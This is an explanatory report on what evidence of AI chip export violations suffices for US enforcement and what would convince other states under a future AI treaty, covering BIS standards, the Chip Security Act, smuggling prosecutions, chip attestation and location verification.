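# Evidence of AI chip violations: what is enough for export enforcement and what would persuade other states

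## Background: AI chips, export controls and treaties that do not yet exist

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic that neural networks need, mainly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type first developed for video games. Nvidia, an American company, sells most of the GPUs used to train and run large AI models. A data centre links thousands of these chips with fast cables so that they can work on one model together.

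The number of chips a developer has determines how long a large training run takes. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer runs 10,000 of them for thirty days (2.6 million seconds) at 40% of peak speed, the total is 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 million × 0.4, or about 10²⁵ operations. Above that level, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. A developer with a hundred H100s would need more than eight years to do the same computation.

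Governments that want to influence AI development have few options besides controlling chips, because data and algorithms are easy to copy. Chips are physical objects that must be made, shipped, housed and powered, and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Controlling chips is still an imperfect way to influence AI development, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability out of fewer operations, so the same number of chips can do more each year.

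### Export controls and diversion

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most capable AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Sending a controlled chip to a restricted destination requires a BIS licence, which covers a particular buyer, place and use, often with conditions. Which chips may be exported changes with policy. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), BIS still allows Nvidia's H200 chip into China case by case, and Congress is trying to bar the next generation, Blackwell.

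Diversion is moving a chip to a place or user that its licence (or, under a treaty, its declaration) does not allow. Typically, a company in a permitted country orders servers, and someone resells or reships them to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to senators on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

A forbidden customer can also use a chip without moving it, by renting it over the internet. A location check would not detect this, because the chip is still at its recorded location. BIS issued a rule on remote access in November 2026. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), an overseas data centre now needs a US licence if it supplies more than 12 million points of processing performance to firms with headquarters in China. BIS calculates a chip's points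 by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s.

BIS can act on a suspected breach without waiting for a court or getting other countries to agree. It can investigate, put a company on a list that cuts off its access to American technology, or refer the case to federal prosecutors. According to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026), the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms by late November 2026, while federal investigators were still examining whether anyone had unlawfully rerouted chips.

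### Keys, signatures and hashes

A chip's ability to supply evidence of its location depends on cryptography. A secret key is a large number that its holder keeps private. A digital signature is a number that the holder computes from a message and the secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

Small numbers can show how signing works. Suppose the secret key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign the message "4", the holder of the secret key raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anybody can check it by raising 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message, so the signature is valid. If a forger guesses 15, the remainder is 9 and the check fails. A forger could easily work out this secret key, because 33 is 3 × 11. Real keys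 of this type replace 33 with a number more than 600 digits long, and their security depends on how hard that number is to factor. Chip makers now mostly use other mathematics, but they still use a secret key to sign and a public key to check.

A valid digital signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this message. The message may still be false, and an unauthorized person may have had the key. But checking the signature requires neither the signer's help nor trust in whoever passed the message on, which makes signatures attractive as evidence.

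A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file of any size. The formula SHA-256, for example, produces 64 characters whether the input is one word or a year of shipping records. Changing a single comma in the records produces a completely different hash. A company can therefore hand over the hash of its records today and the records themselves next year, and the recipient can recompute the hash to check whether anyone altered them in between. Cryptographers call this a commitment. If outsiders could guess the records, the company adds random characters before hashing so that the recipient can't find the contents by trying likely versions until one matches.

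An on-chip security mechanism puts these tools inside the processor. At the factory, the maker gives each chip its own secret key, stored in a walled-off part of the chip that signs with the key but never releases it. When a checker sends a fresh random number, that part signs the number together with, for instance, the chip's identity and a hash of the low-level software it is running. Because the number is new each time, nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one. The signed reply is an attestation, a statement about the chip's identity or condition. To show that the key belongs to a genuine chip, the maker signs the chip's public key with a key of its own, so trust in all of a maker's chips depends on a single root key.

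Ping-based location verification adds timing to attestation. A server at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a ten-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The attestation ties the reply to a key, but linking that key to a place and an owner takes further argument.

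### The Chip Security Act

American exporters do not yet have to build in any such check. The Chip Security Act, proposed in May 2025, would require them to verify where chips end up, and its sponsors told colleagues at the time that the technology already existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it that same month by 42 votes to 0, in a version with longer deadlines than the original. Rehman (2026) complains about the longer deadlines in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

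Nvidia belongs to the association, but its engineers may not share the association's doubts. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). His account is a sponsor's recollection, with nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

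The company's conduct since then lends it some support. On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its GPUs must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers use to show the identity and location of their chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool dates from 2025, covers more than 100,000 GPUs and produces records that feed BIS audits. So Nvidia can locate the chips of customers who cooperate, but smugglers will not cooperate, and the tool covers a small share of the millions of data-centre GPUs that Nvidia has sold.

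The bill would allow several ways of keeping track of exported chips, though reporters often describe it as a requirement for location trackers, as in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered a full text as a House amendment in June 2026. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Secretary one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. The term is much broader than the on-chip mechanism described above. It covers periodic audits at the customer's site, periodic statements by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, ping-based location verification, and anything else the Secretary finds good enough. (The bill calls the company statements "attestations", but they are unrelated to signed attestations.)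 The Secretary could vary the mechanism by region and by customer, and could implement the Act without requiring any chip to respond to pings.

Several limits in Huizenga's text affect what a treaty could borrow from it. The text does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch (to turn a chip off remotely), geofencing (to stop a chip working outside a set area) or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. It covers only products for AI data centres and exempts every chip inside the United States. It also does not cover chips that Chinese companies design and make for the Chinese market. None of these limits is a serious defect for export enforcement, since BIS wants to know whether American chips have been diverted abroad. But few states would join a treaty whose checks excluded one party's entire territory.

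Congress is considering adding the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. According to reports in July 2026, the Senate's version would include three export-control bills: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions. The chip measures were still only candidates for inclusion when Reuters published *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) on 10 November, though a national-security scandal around Huang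 had given them new momentum.

Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the bills on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal calls Scott the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text, but Bloomberg expected it within days. If the President signs the bill before the end of the year and the deadline in Huizenga's text survives, the requirement would take effect by the end of 2027.

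### What an AI treaty would have to check

No treaty that limits AI and verifies the limits is in force. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not cap computing. Most proposals for such a treaty would have governments verify some combination of three things. Each party would declare its large data centres and the number of chips in each, and inspectors or signed reports from the chips would confirm that the declared chips are there. Each party would keep its training runs under a limit, perhaps a number of operations like the one worked out above, and a monitor would check records of what the chips had been doing. Each party would also have to satisfy the others that it has no undeclared chips.

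Hidden chips are the hardest to monitor because they provide no signature to examine. The monitor has to estimate their number by subtracting the chips accounted for from the number produced. If factories have made a million chips of some type, and the parties declare 960,000 and document the scrapping of 15,000, then 25,000 are missing. On the earlier figures, that is enough to perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a month. To find out who has them, the monitor would need intelligence, satellite images, electricity records or an inspection of a suspicious building, and a government under suspicion will contest every one of these.

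### One chip, two audiences

The same signed reply from a chip would have to convince very different people in export enforcement than under a treaty.

An export case might begin when BIS has licensed a cloud company in Malaysia to hold 2,000 chips and 300 of them stop responding to pings. BIS staff treat this as a lead, which justifies looking further but does not establish a violation. They pull the freight records, question the company and send an officer, who finds empty racks. BIS can now refuse the company's next licence and pass the file to prosecutors. It has had to satisfy its own officials, and may later have to satisfy an American judge and jury, but it does not need China's consent. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that when Beijing protested against the three chip bills in July, its embassy spokesperson, Liu Chang, condemned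 the policy but acknowledged that the defence bill is a domestic American matter.

Suppose that a treaty is in force and that the United States, as monitor, accuses China, the host, of running an undeclared data centre. The United States publishes signed replies from 300 chips at the site. China answers that an American company made the chips and holds the root key, so Americans could have produced all the signatures without the chips. Brazil and India, as third states, must decide whether to support sanctions. They can verify the signatures themselves, but the signatures would also pass the check if China were right.

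In the Malaysian case, BIS gathered export-grade evidence, which is good enough for one government to investigate, restrict trade or prosecute under its own law. Brazil and India lack internationally persuasive evidence, which states with no stake in the accusation can check and find credible, and which the accused state cannot dismiss as the accuser's fabrication. The second standard is not necessarily higher, because American prosecutors have to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt, a rule that does not apply to foreign ministries.

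## How much proof export enforcement needs

Most export cases never reach a jury. BIS can take several steps without one, each with its own standard of proof, and some of those standards are very low. The Malaysian cloud company whose 300 chips stopped responding to pings could lose much of its access to American technology without BIS proving that any chip had left the building.

### From a red flag to a conviction

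BIS's Export Administration Regulations put the first duty on sellers. A red flag is a fact about a sale that ought to make the seller suspicious, such as a company with no history in AI ordering thousands of GPUs, or a customer's building having too little power to run them. As Avellar and Grunewald explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a seller who sees a red flag must inquire and may not "self-blind" by avoiding information. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does with their chips unless they had "knowledge" of the plan, but the regulations define knowledge to include "awareness of a high probability".

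An alert from a chip can therefore change a seller's legal position before BIS hears of it. If Nvidia learned that 300 chips in Malaysia had stopped reporting and shipped the same customer 300 more without asking why, it would have trouble claiming later that it did not know.

BIS can also act without showing that anyone has broken a rule, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The letter tells the company that it now needs a licence for a certain product, customer or destination, because BIS sees an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to a forbidden use. Nvidia received such a letter about the H100 in August 2022, six weeks before the general controls on AI chips. Another in April 2025 covered the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with those controls. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

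The Unverified List names foreign companies that BIS has tried and failed to check. In an end-use check, an American official visits the customer to see whether the goods are where they should be and the customer is what it claimed to be. BIS can list the company without any evidence of diversion if the official can't complete the check for reasons outside the American government's control, for example because nobody answers the door or the host government won't allow the visit. Exporters can no longer use licence exceptions (standing permissions to ship without applying) for a listed company, and must get a signed statement from it before sending goods that need no licence. Under a policy adopted in October 2022, BIS can add a company to the Unverified List if the host government blocks a check for sixty days, and to the Entity List after sixty more days.

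The Entity List is much harsher. Exporters need a licence to send a listed company the goods that its entry specifies, often everything under BIS's jurisdiction, and BIS usually refuses. The standard for listing a company is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it is involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court used the phrase "specific and articulable facts" for the evidence a police officer needs to stop and frisk someone, which is more than a hunch but less than the grounds for an arrest. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury adds companies by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. It does not have to hear from the company first or show it the evidence.

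If 300 chips stop responding, that alone might not meet the Entity List standard, because a broken network switch would also explain it. The evidence would almost certainly meet the standard if the racks were also empty and the lease was forged.

BIS can issue a temporary denial order, which bars a company from dealing in American-controlled goods for up to 180 days and can be renewed. A Commerce official can sign it without hearing from the company if BIS shows that the order is "necessary in the public interest to prevent an imminent violation". Under the regulations, a violation can be imminent either in time or "in degree of likelihood", so BIS does not need to know when the next shipment will leave.

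Companies have few ways to contest any of this in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the statute under which companies ordinarily sue federal agencies, so a listed company generally has to ask the officials who listed it to reverse the decision.

Investigators first go before a judge when they want a search warrant, for which they must show probable cause. The Supreme Court described this in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) as a "fair probability" that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The same standard governs arrests and grand jury indictments. An American warrant has no force in Malaysia, where US officials who want to inspect a warehouse depend on an end-use check and the host government's consent.

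For a civil penalty, BIS has to prove to an administrative law judge that the violation more likely happened than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities. It doesn't have to prove intent for most violations, so a company that shipped by mistake can still be fined. The maximum fine is roughly $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If a company sold 300 H100s at $30,000 each, the transaction would be worth $9 million and the fine could reach $18 million.

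A criminal conviction under the Export Control Reform Act can bring up to twenty years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. Location evidence is least useful in these cases, because a signed reply might place a GPU in Shenzhen without showing whether the person who sold it to a Malaysian reseller knew where it was going. Prosecutors need messages, payments or witnesses to show that.

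### What prosecutors have used so far

Two large cases show the kinds of evidence American investigators collect. The Department of Justice announced the first, Operation Gatekeeper, in December 2025. According to its *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. Two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, allegedly worked with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company to get around the controls.

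The second case, from March 2026, concerns servers made by Super Micro, a California company. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a pass-through buyer in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", that ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The defendants are a Super Micro co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang Chang; and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun. They allegedly had many of the servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

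| Kind of evidence | Operation Gatekeeper | Super Micro case |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Shipping papers that described GPUs as generic computer parts | Records naming Company-1 as the end user; false leases for data-centre space |
| Money | More than $50 million in wire transfers from China | Payments through New York financial institutions |
| Hardware and labels | Seized goods; GPUs relabelled with a fake brand, "SANDKYAN" | Thousands of dummy servers; serial-number stickers moved with a hair dryer |
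| Communications | Conversations about giving American authorities false information | Encrypted messages about quantities, destinations in China and concealment |
| Cameras | None mentioned | Surveillance footage of men preparing the dummy servers |
| Trackers or cooperating witnesses | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Output from the chips | None mentioned | None mentioned |

The last row is not conclusive, because a press release may leave out evidence that investigators hold. But the paperwork, money and messages seem to have been enough for charges in both cases. They also bear on intent, which a chip's reply would not.

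The two Operation Gatekeeper cases are at different stages, and press accounts sometimes blur the difference. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, and the court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026. Yuan and Gong had only been charged when the department made its announcement. Accounts of the amount also differ. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported from the plea agreement that Hsu's company sold Chinese businesses $160 million worth of chips, while the department's figure includes attempted exports by Hsu and others.

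Nobody had been convicted in the Super Micro case when the Justice Department announced it. Officers arrested Liaw and Sun in California, and Chang was a fugitive. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), from the following month, still describes the charges as unproven. Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, argues that the accused men deceived the company.

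The Super Micro allegations describe how ordinary chip checks can fail. The manufacturer's compliance staff grew suspicious of Company-1, put holds on its shipments and began audits. According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked to remove the holds, and Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce the false leases. Company-1's warehouse held dummy servers during the manufacturer's audit in August 2025, and Sun and another broker staged some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Avellar and Grunewald write that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during that inspection. They advise inspectors to compare the credentials of the people they meet with those the company submitted beforehand, and to test whether the equipment works.

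An inspector could have asked a sample of the servers to sign a random number with a chip's secret key. This test would have been much harder to fake than a sticker because a dummy server has no such key. The conspirators would have needed real chips in the warehouse, or a way to pass the number to chips elsewhere for signing.

American authorities use electronic location evidence from tracking devices, though not from the chips themselves. In August 2025, Reuters reported that officials had secretly put trackers into targeted shipments. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) repeats Reuters' description of these shipments as at high risk of diversion, and SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025) relays that the trackers help officials build cases. A tracker shows where the box or server went until someone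 removes it. An agent can also testify about when the tracker was installed and in which box, so prosecutors can tie it to a particular shipment without relying on the manufacturer's keys.

### What location checks would add

BIS gets leads from trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, voluntary disclosures and overseas end-use checks, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Outsiders can also find leads in public records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research organisation C4ADS, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to identify three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips "likely" reach Chinese users. The report traced the ownership of one chip importer, already under American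 scrutiny, whose business was worth $4.6 billion. Evidence that a pathway is likely would not secure a conviction, but it is a good reason to open an investigation.

These sources still miss a great deal of smuggling. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but indictments and journalists have exposed only a little over ten schemes. The estimate is uncertain because researchers infer the number of undetected chips from detected schemes.

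CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Feldgoise and his colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most detailed assessment so far of whether location checks could help. It judges each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The methods include physical, video and mail-in inspections, inventory management software, and several ways for a chip to establish its own location, including satellite positioning, inference from the networks it connects to, and ping-based location verification. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

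Avellar and Grunewald rate "random return requests", in which a regulator tells a customer at short notice to send back particular chips, as highly effective. These requests seem very similar to the mail-in inspections that CSET found insufficiently secure. Their effectiveness may depend largely on how short the notice is, since a smuggler given a week might be able to bring a chip back from China.

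CSET researchers compared inspections with pings by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This result is strong within the model, but nobody knows the real rate of diversion, and the comparison measures only detection. An inspector who finds empty racks can describe them to a jury, while an officer with a missed ping still has to find out why it was missed.

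CSET similarly concludes that location checks would help enforcement "by generating leads and imposing costs on chip smugglers", at a feasible but not trivial cost, and recommends physical inspections to investigate the leads. It also warns of "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added cost would make some smugglers give up, but that the number is "unknowable". He also thinks enforcement can't be expected to stop smuggling completely and its realistic goal is to break up large rings.

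Avellar and Grunewald point out that pings reveal little while chips are being shipped or stored in a warehouse. A boxed GPU has no power or network connection, so it can't reply. The Super Micro servers allegedly disappeared during this stage. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, and servers that moved so quickly may never have been switched on in Southeast Asia. If so, a ping system would have recorded them as not yet online, just as it would an honest customer's servers waiting for a building to be finished. BIS would have to decide how many weeks chips could go without replying.

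CSET proposes making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even if the chip changes hands several times. To avoid conflicts of interest, a third party certified by BIS would run the landmark servers and the servers that collect reports. This would keep Nvidia from monitoring its own customers and give BIS evidence from an operator with no stake in the sale. A foreign government might not trust an operator certified by BIS.

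### The Chip Security Act's wording

The *Chip Security Act* would determine how easily a missing reply leads to a report to BIS, and its wording on this has changed. Huizenga's original 2025 House bill would require a licence holder to report promptly if it "obtains credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. His June 2026 text would let the Commerce Secretary require a report whenever security mechanisms "fail to confirm" that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern.

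Under the 2025 wording, the Malaysian company might decide that 300 silent chips behind a faulty switch were not credible information, and not report them. The June wording gives a company "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism, after which it must report the silence. BIS would learn of the problem earlier, but it would also receive many reports of harmless faults.

In other respects the June text requires less. The 2025 bill made reporting compulsory, while the June text says only that the final rule "may include" it. The 2025 bill also required a report if chips were anywhere other than the location in the licence application. The June text covers only diversion to a destination of concern, which means a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or another that the Secretary names. If the Malaysian company moved its chips to Bangkok and they kept replying from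 there, the 2025 bill would require a report and the June text would not. The narrower scope matches what Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said she wanted. Faisal quotes her as saying that every exported chip "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

Supporters have defended the bill partly on privacy grounds. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that companies would hold the location data and notify authorities only if they obtained credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This fairly describes the 2025 reporting duty but omits a clause in both versions that would let the Secretary keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip and require companies to supply the information for it.

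The June text also lets the Secretary accept mechanisms that the bill does not name if they can "verifiably demonstrate with significant confidence" that a chip has not been diverted. The bill does not define "significant confidence" or attach a probability to it. The three mechanisms it does name (on-site audits, company statements and pings) must meet a general requirement of "reliable verification", but the bill does not expressly apply the "significant confidence" standard to them. A new technique would therefore face a more explicit test than an auditor's visit, which looks odd after the Super Micro allegations.

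The rules on company statements raise a similar problem. The June text accepts a statement that all chips are accounted for from a company headquartered in the United States, one of its subsidiaries, or another body the Secretary considers reliable. The Secretary must also find that the American company or its subsidiaries keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. The bill does not spell out an equivalent condition for the third group, so it is unclear what a Malaysian or Emirati company would have to show. In practice, most parties who could vouch for a chip would be American, and an American official would choose the rest.

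The Super Micro case suggests that American nationality is not much protection against fraud, since the manufacturer was American and one of the accused sat on its board. The continuous-control condition would probably have excluded Super Micro from vouching for servers it had sold to Company-1, because it no longer operated them. The condition would better suit an American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Malaysia.

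The June text applies two sections of the Export Control Reform Act that affect what outsiders could learn. One keeps much of what companies tell BIS confidential, and the other limits court review. If BIS found that 300 chips had vanished, it could therefore act on the finding while the underlying records stayed secret. The timetable is also a weakness, because the Secretary would not have to estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms on a large scale until two years after enactment, a year after the requirement itself was due.

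### Getting a chip's reply into court

Prosecutors may eventually want to use a chip's reply at trial, and American rules would make this fairly easy. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering an item must produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what that side claims. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could accept it as genuine, and the jury then decides how much weight it deserves. For a machine's output, one way to meet this standard is with evidence describing the process or system "and showing that it produces an accurate result".

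Suppose a landmark server in Hong Kong sent a challenge to one of the missing Malaysian chips and logged a valid signature six milliseconds later. Even at the speed of light, the signal could have travelled at most 900 kilometres each way, so the chip could not have been in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres away. To get the log admitted as evidence, prosecutors could call the engineer who runs the server to explain how it works.

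Since December 2017, US prosecutors have often been able to authenticate electronic records without calling an engineer to testify. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 902(13), a record from an electronic process counts as authentic if a qualified person certifies in writing that the process produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) does the same for copies of data "authenticated by a process of digital identification", which usually means that the copy and the original have the same hash. Prosecutors must give the defence advance notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate. The certificate proves only that the record is authentic, so the defence can still argue that it is wrong or irrelevant.

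A server outside the United States makes this harder. Rule 902(13) relies on the certificates described in two other provisions, and the one for foreign records applies only in civil cases. In a criminal trial, prosecutors might have to fly the engineer in to testify or use a separate statute on foreign business records. This is a practical reason to have an American operator keep the official logs, although a foreign government would probably prefer a non-American one.

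The rule against hearsay, which keeps out many statements made outside court, applies to statements by people, so it should not exclude a location log that a server generates automatically. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of illegally re-entering the United States said that agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. Prosecutors showed a Google Earth image with a marker and coordinates for the place of arrest, and the federal appeals court held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically. The court treated possible errors by the machine as a question of authentication.

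Inferring a distance from a delay might also require expert testimony. Rule 702 allows such testimony only if the side offering it shows that it more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. The public comment period ended in February 2026. If the judiciary adopts the rule, the earliest it could take effect under the usual timetable is December 2027.

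The proposal exempts the output of "simple scientific instruments". A log that records only a signature and a delay could plausibly qualify, since it is little more than a clock reading. Software that combined delays from twenty servers to estimate that a chip was probably in Shenzhen would be much harder to describe as a simple instrument, so prosecutors would be wise to call an expert witness.

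## What makes evidence persuasive between states, and whether the bar is really higher

A federal judge can let a jury see a chip's location log because both sides in an American trial have to accept the judge's rulings. No one has that authority over the United States and China unless both governments grant it. A government that publishes evidence of a treaty violation has to convince several audiences, each of which can apply its own standard.

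The phrase "internationally persuasive evidence" predates the debate about AI. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, complained that the Clinton administration had offered none for its claim that Iran was pursuing nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. As in the dispute over the 300 signed replies, such evidence has to convince states with no stake in the accusation, and the accused must not be able to dismiss it as a fabrication.

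### Four audiences

The accuser's public has to pay for a response. If the United States abandoned an AI treaty over a hidden Chinese data centre, American companies might lose sales and taxpayers might have to fund an arms race in computing. In *After Detection—What?* (1961), Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted evidence that would "impress the public as authoritative and impartial".

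The accused government usually already knows whether it cheated. Evidence reduces how much that government can deny before others conclude that it is lying. If a company or ministry has hidden chips from the country's leaders, however, the evidence may give those leaders a reason to look for the chips.

Experts in third states such as Brazil and India can check a digital signature in less than a second, but few could open a chip and find out whether its secret key leaks. These states also trade heavily with both the United States and China, so they are not really neutral. A more usable test is whether a government that did not care which side was right would find the evidence credible.

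A treaty body or court applies written rules and hears the accused. If it issues a finding, governments without their own experts can rely on it.

### Seven properties

Suppose China declares 1,000 AI chips at a data centre and inspectors from a treaty body report finding 4,000. They have a signed reply from each chip, a full log of the visit and permission to come back. No American chose the inspectors, built their equipment or holds the keys. Any government can check the replies, and China gets a copy of everything and time to respond. This evidence has all seven properties below, and the last column describes how each could be missing while the other six remain.

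| Property | Meaning | How it alone could be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | The evidence comes from the source that the inspectors name | A thief copied the secret keys out of the chips, and a laptop signed the replies |
| Unaltered | Nobody has changed it since | A clerk changed the date of the visit from June to July, when the limit took effect |
| Complete | Nobody has left out anything that would change the conclusion | The inspectors omitted a notice in which China had reported the other 3,000 chips |
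| Repeatable | Somebody else could run the test again and get the same result | A fire destroyed the building the day after the visit |
| Independent of the accuser | The accuser does not control the people, equipment or keys | An American company holds the root key for all the chips |
| Transferable | Someone who was not there can check it without trusting the presenter | The inspectors counted the chips by eye and can offer only their word |
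| Open to reply | The accused can examine it and answer | The treaty body showed it to every government except China's, which could have explained that 3,000 of the chips were broken and awaiting disposal |

Third states would probably forgive the fire, which was nobody's fault. The root key is a more lasting problem, because China could object to it even if every American involved had behaved honestly.

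Some cryptographic evidence convinces the inspector who checks it but nobody else. Suppose an inspector and a chip share a secret key, and the chip uses it to compute a short tag for each message. The inspector recomputes the tag with the same key. If the tags match, the inspector knows the chip sent the message, because nobody else has the key and the inspector didn't make the original tag. An official from another state, such as Brazil, can't draw that conclusion, because the inspector could have made the tag. Digital signatures solve this problem because the inspector holds only the public key, which can check signatures but not create them.

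Intelligence often fails to persuade other states for a similar reason. An intercepted phone call may convince Washington, but Brazil can't check it unless American officials reveal how they got it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists national intelligence among six ways of checking compliance with an AI treaty. The paper notes that states may be able to use intelligence without anyone's cooperation, but that it is "harder for third parties to verify".

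### What the International Court of Justice has asked for

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, has had to decide what counts as proof when the evidence is in territory that one government controls. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain first argued that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness, a naval officer called Kovacic, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers a few days before the explosions.

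The ICJ (1949) did not think this was enough. It treated what Kovacic had heard from others as "allegations falling short of conclusive evidence" and held that such a serious charge required more certainty.

Britain also argued that whoever laid the mines, Albania must have known about them. On this claim the Court allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", because a state's control of its territory often prevents the victim from getting direct proof. The inferences still had to "leave no room for reasonable doubt". The Court also held that Albania's control of the waters did not by itself prove knowledge or shift the burden of proof.

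The Court then sent its own experts to the Albanian coast. On a moonless night in January 1949, a blacked-out motor ship sailed past a lookout post while experts from both governments and Albanian officials watched. They saw the ship and heard its motor from 1,800 metres away. The Court concluded, by eleven votes to five, that Albania was responsible because it must have known about the minelaying and had not warned the British ships. Judge Zoričić, who dissented, noted that nobody knew on which night the mines were laid or what the weather had been. Still, the test had several of the properties in the table, since neither party ran it, others could have repeated it, and Albania could watch and object.

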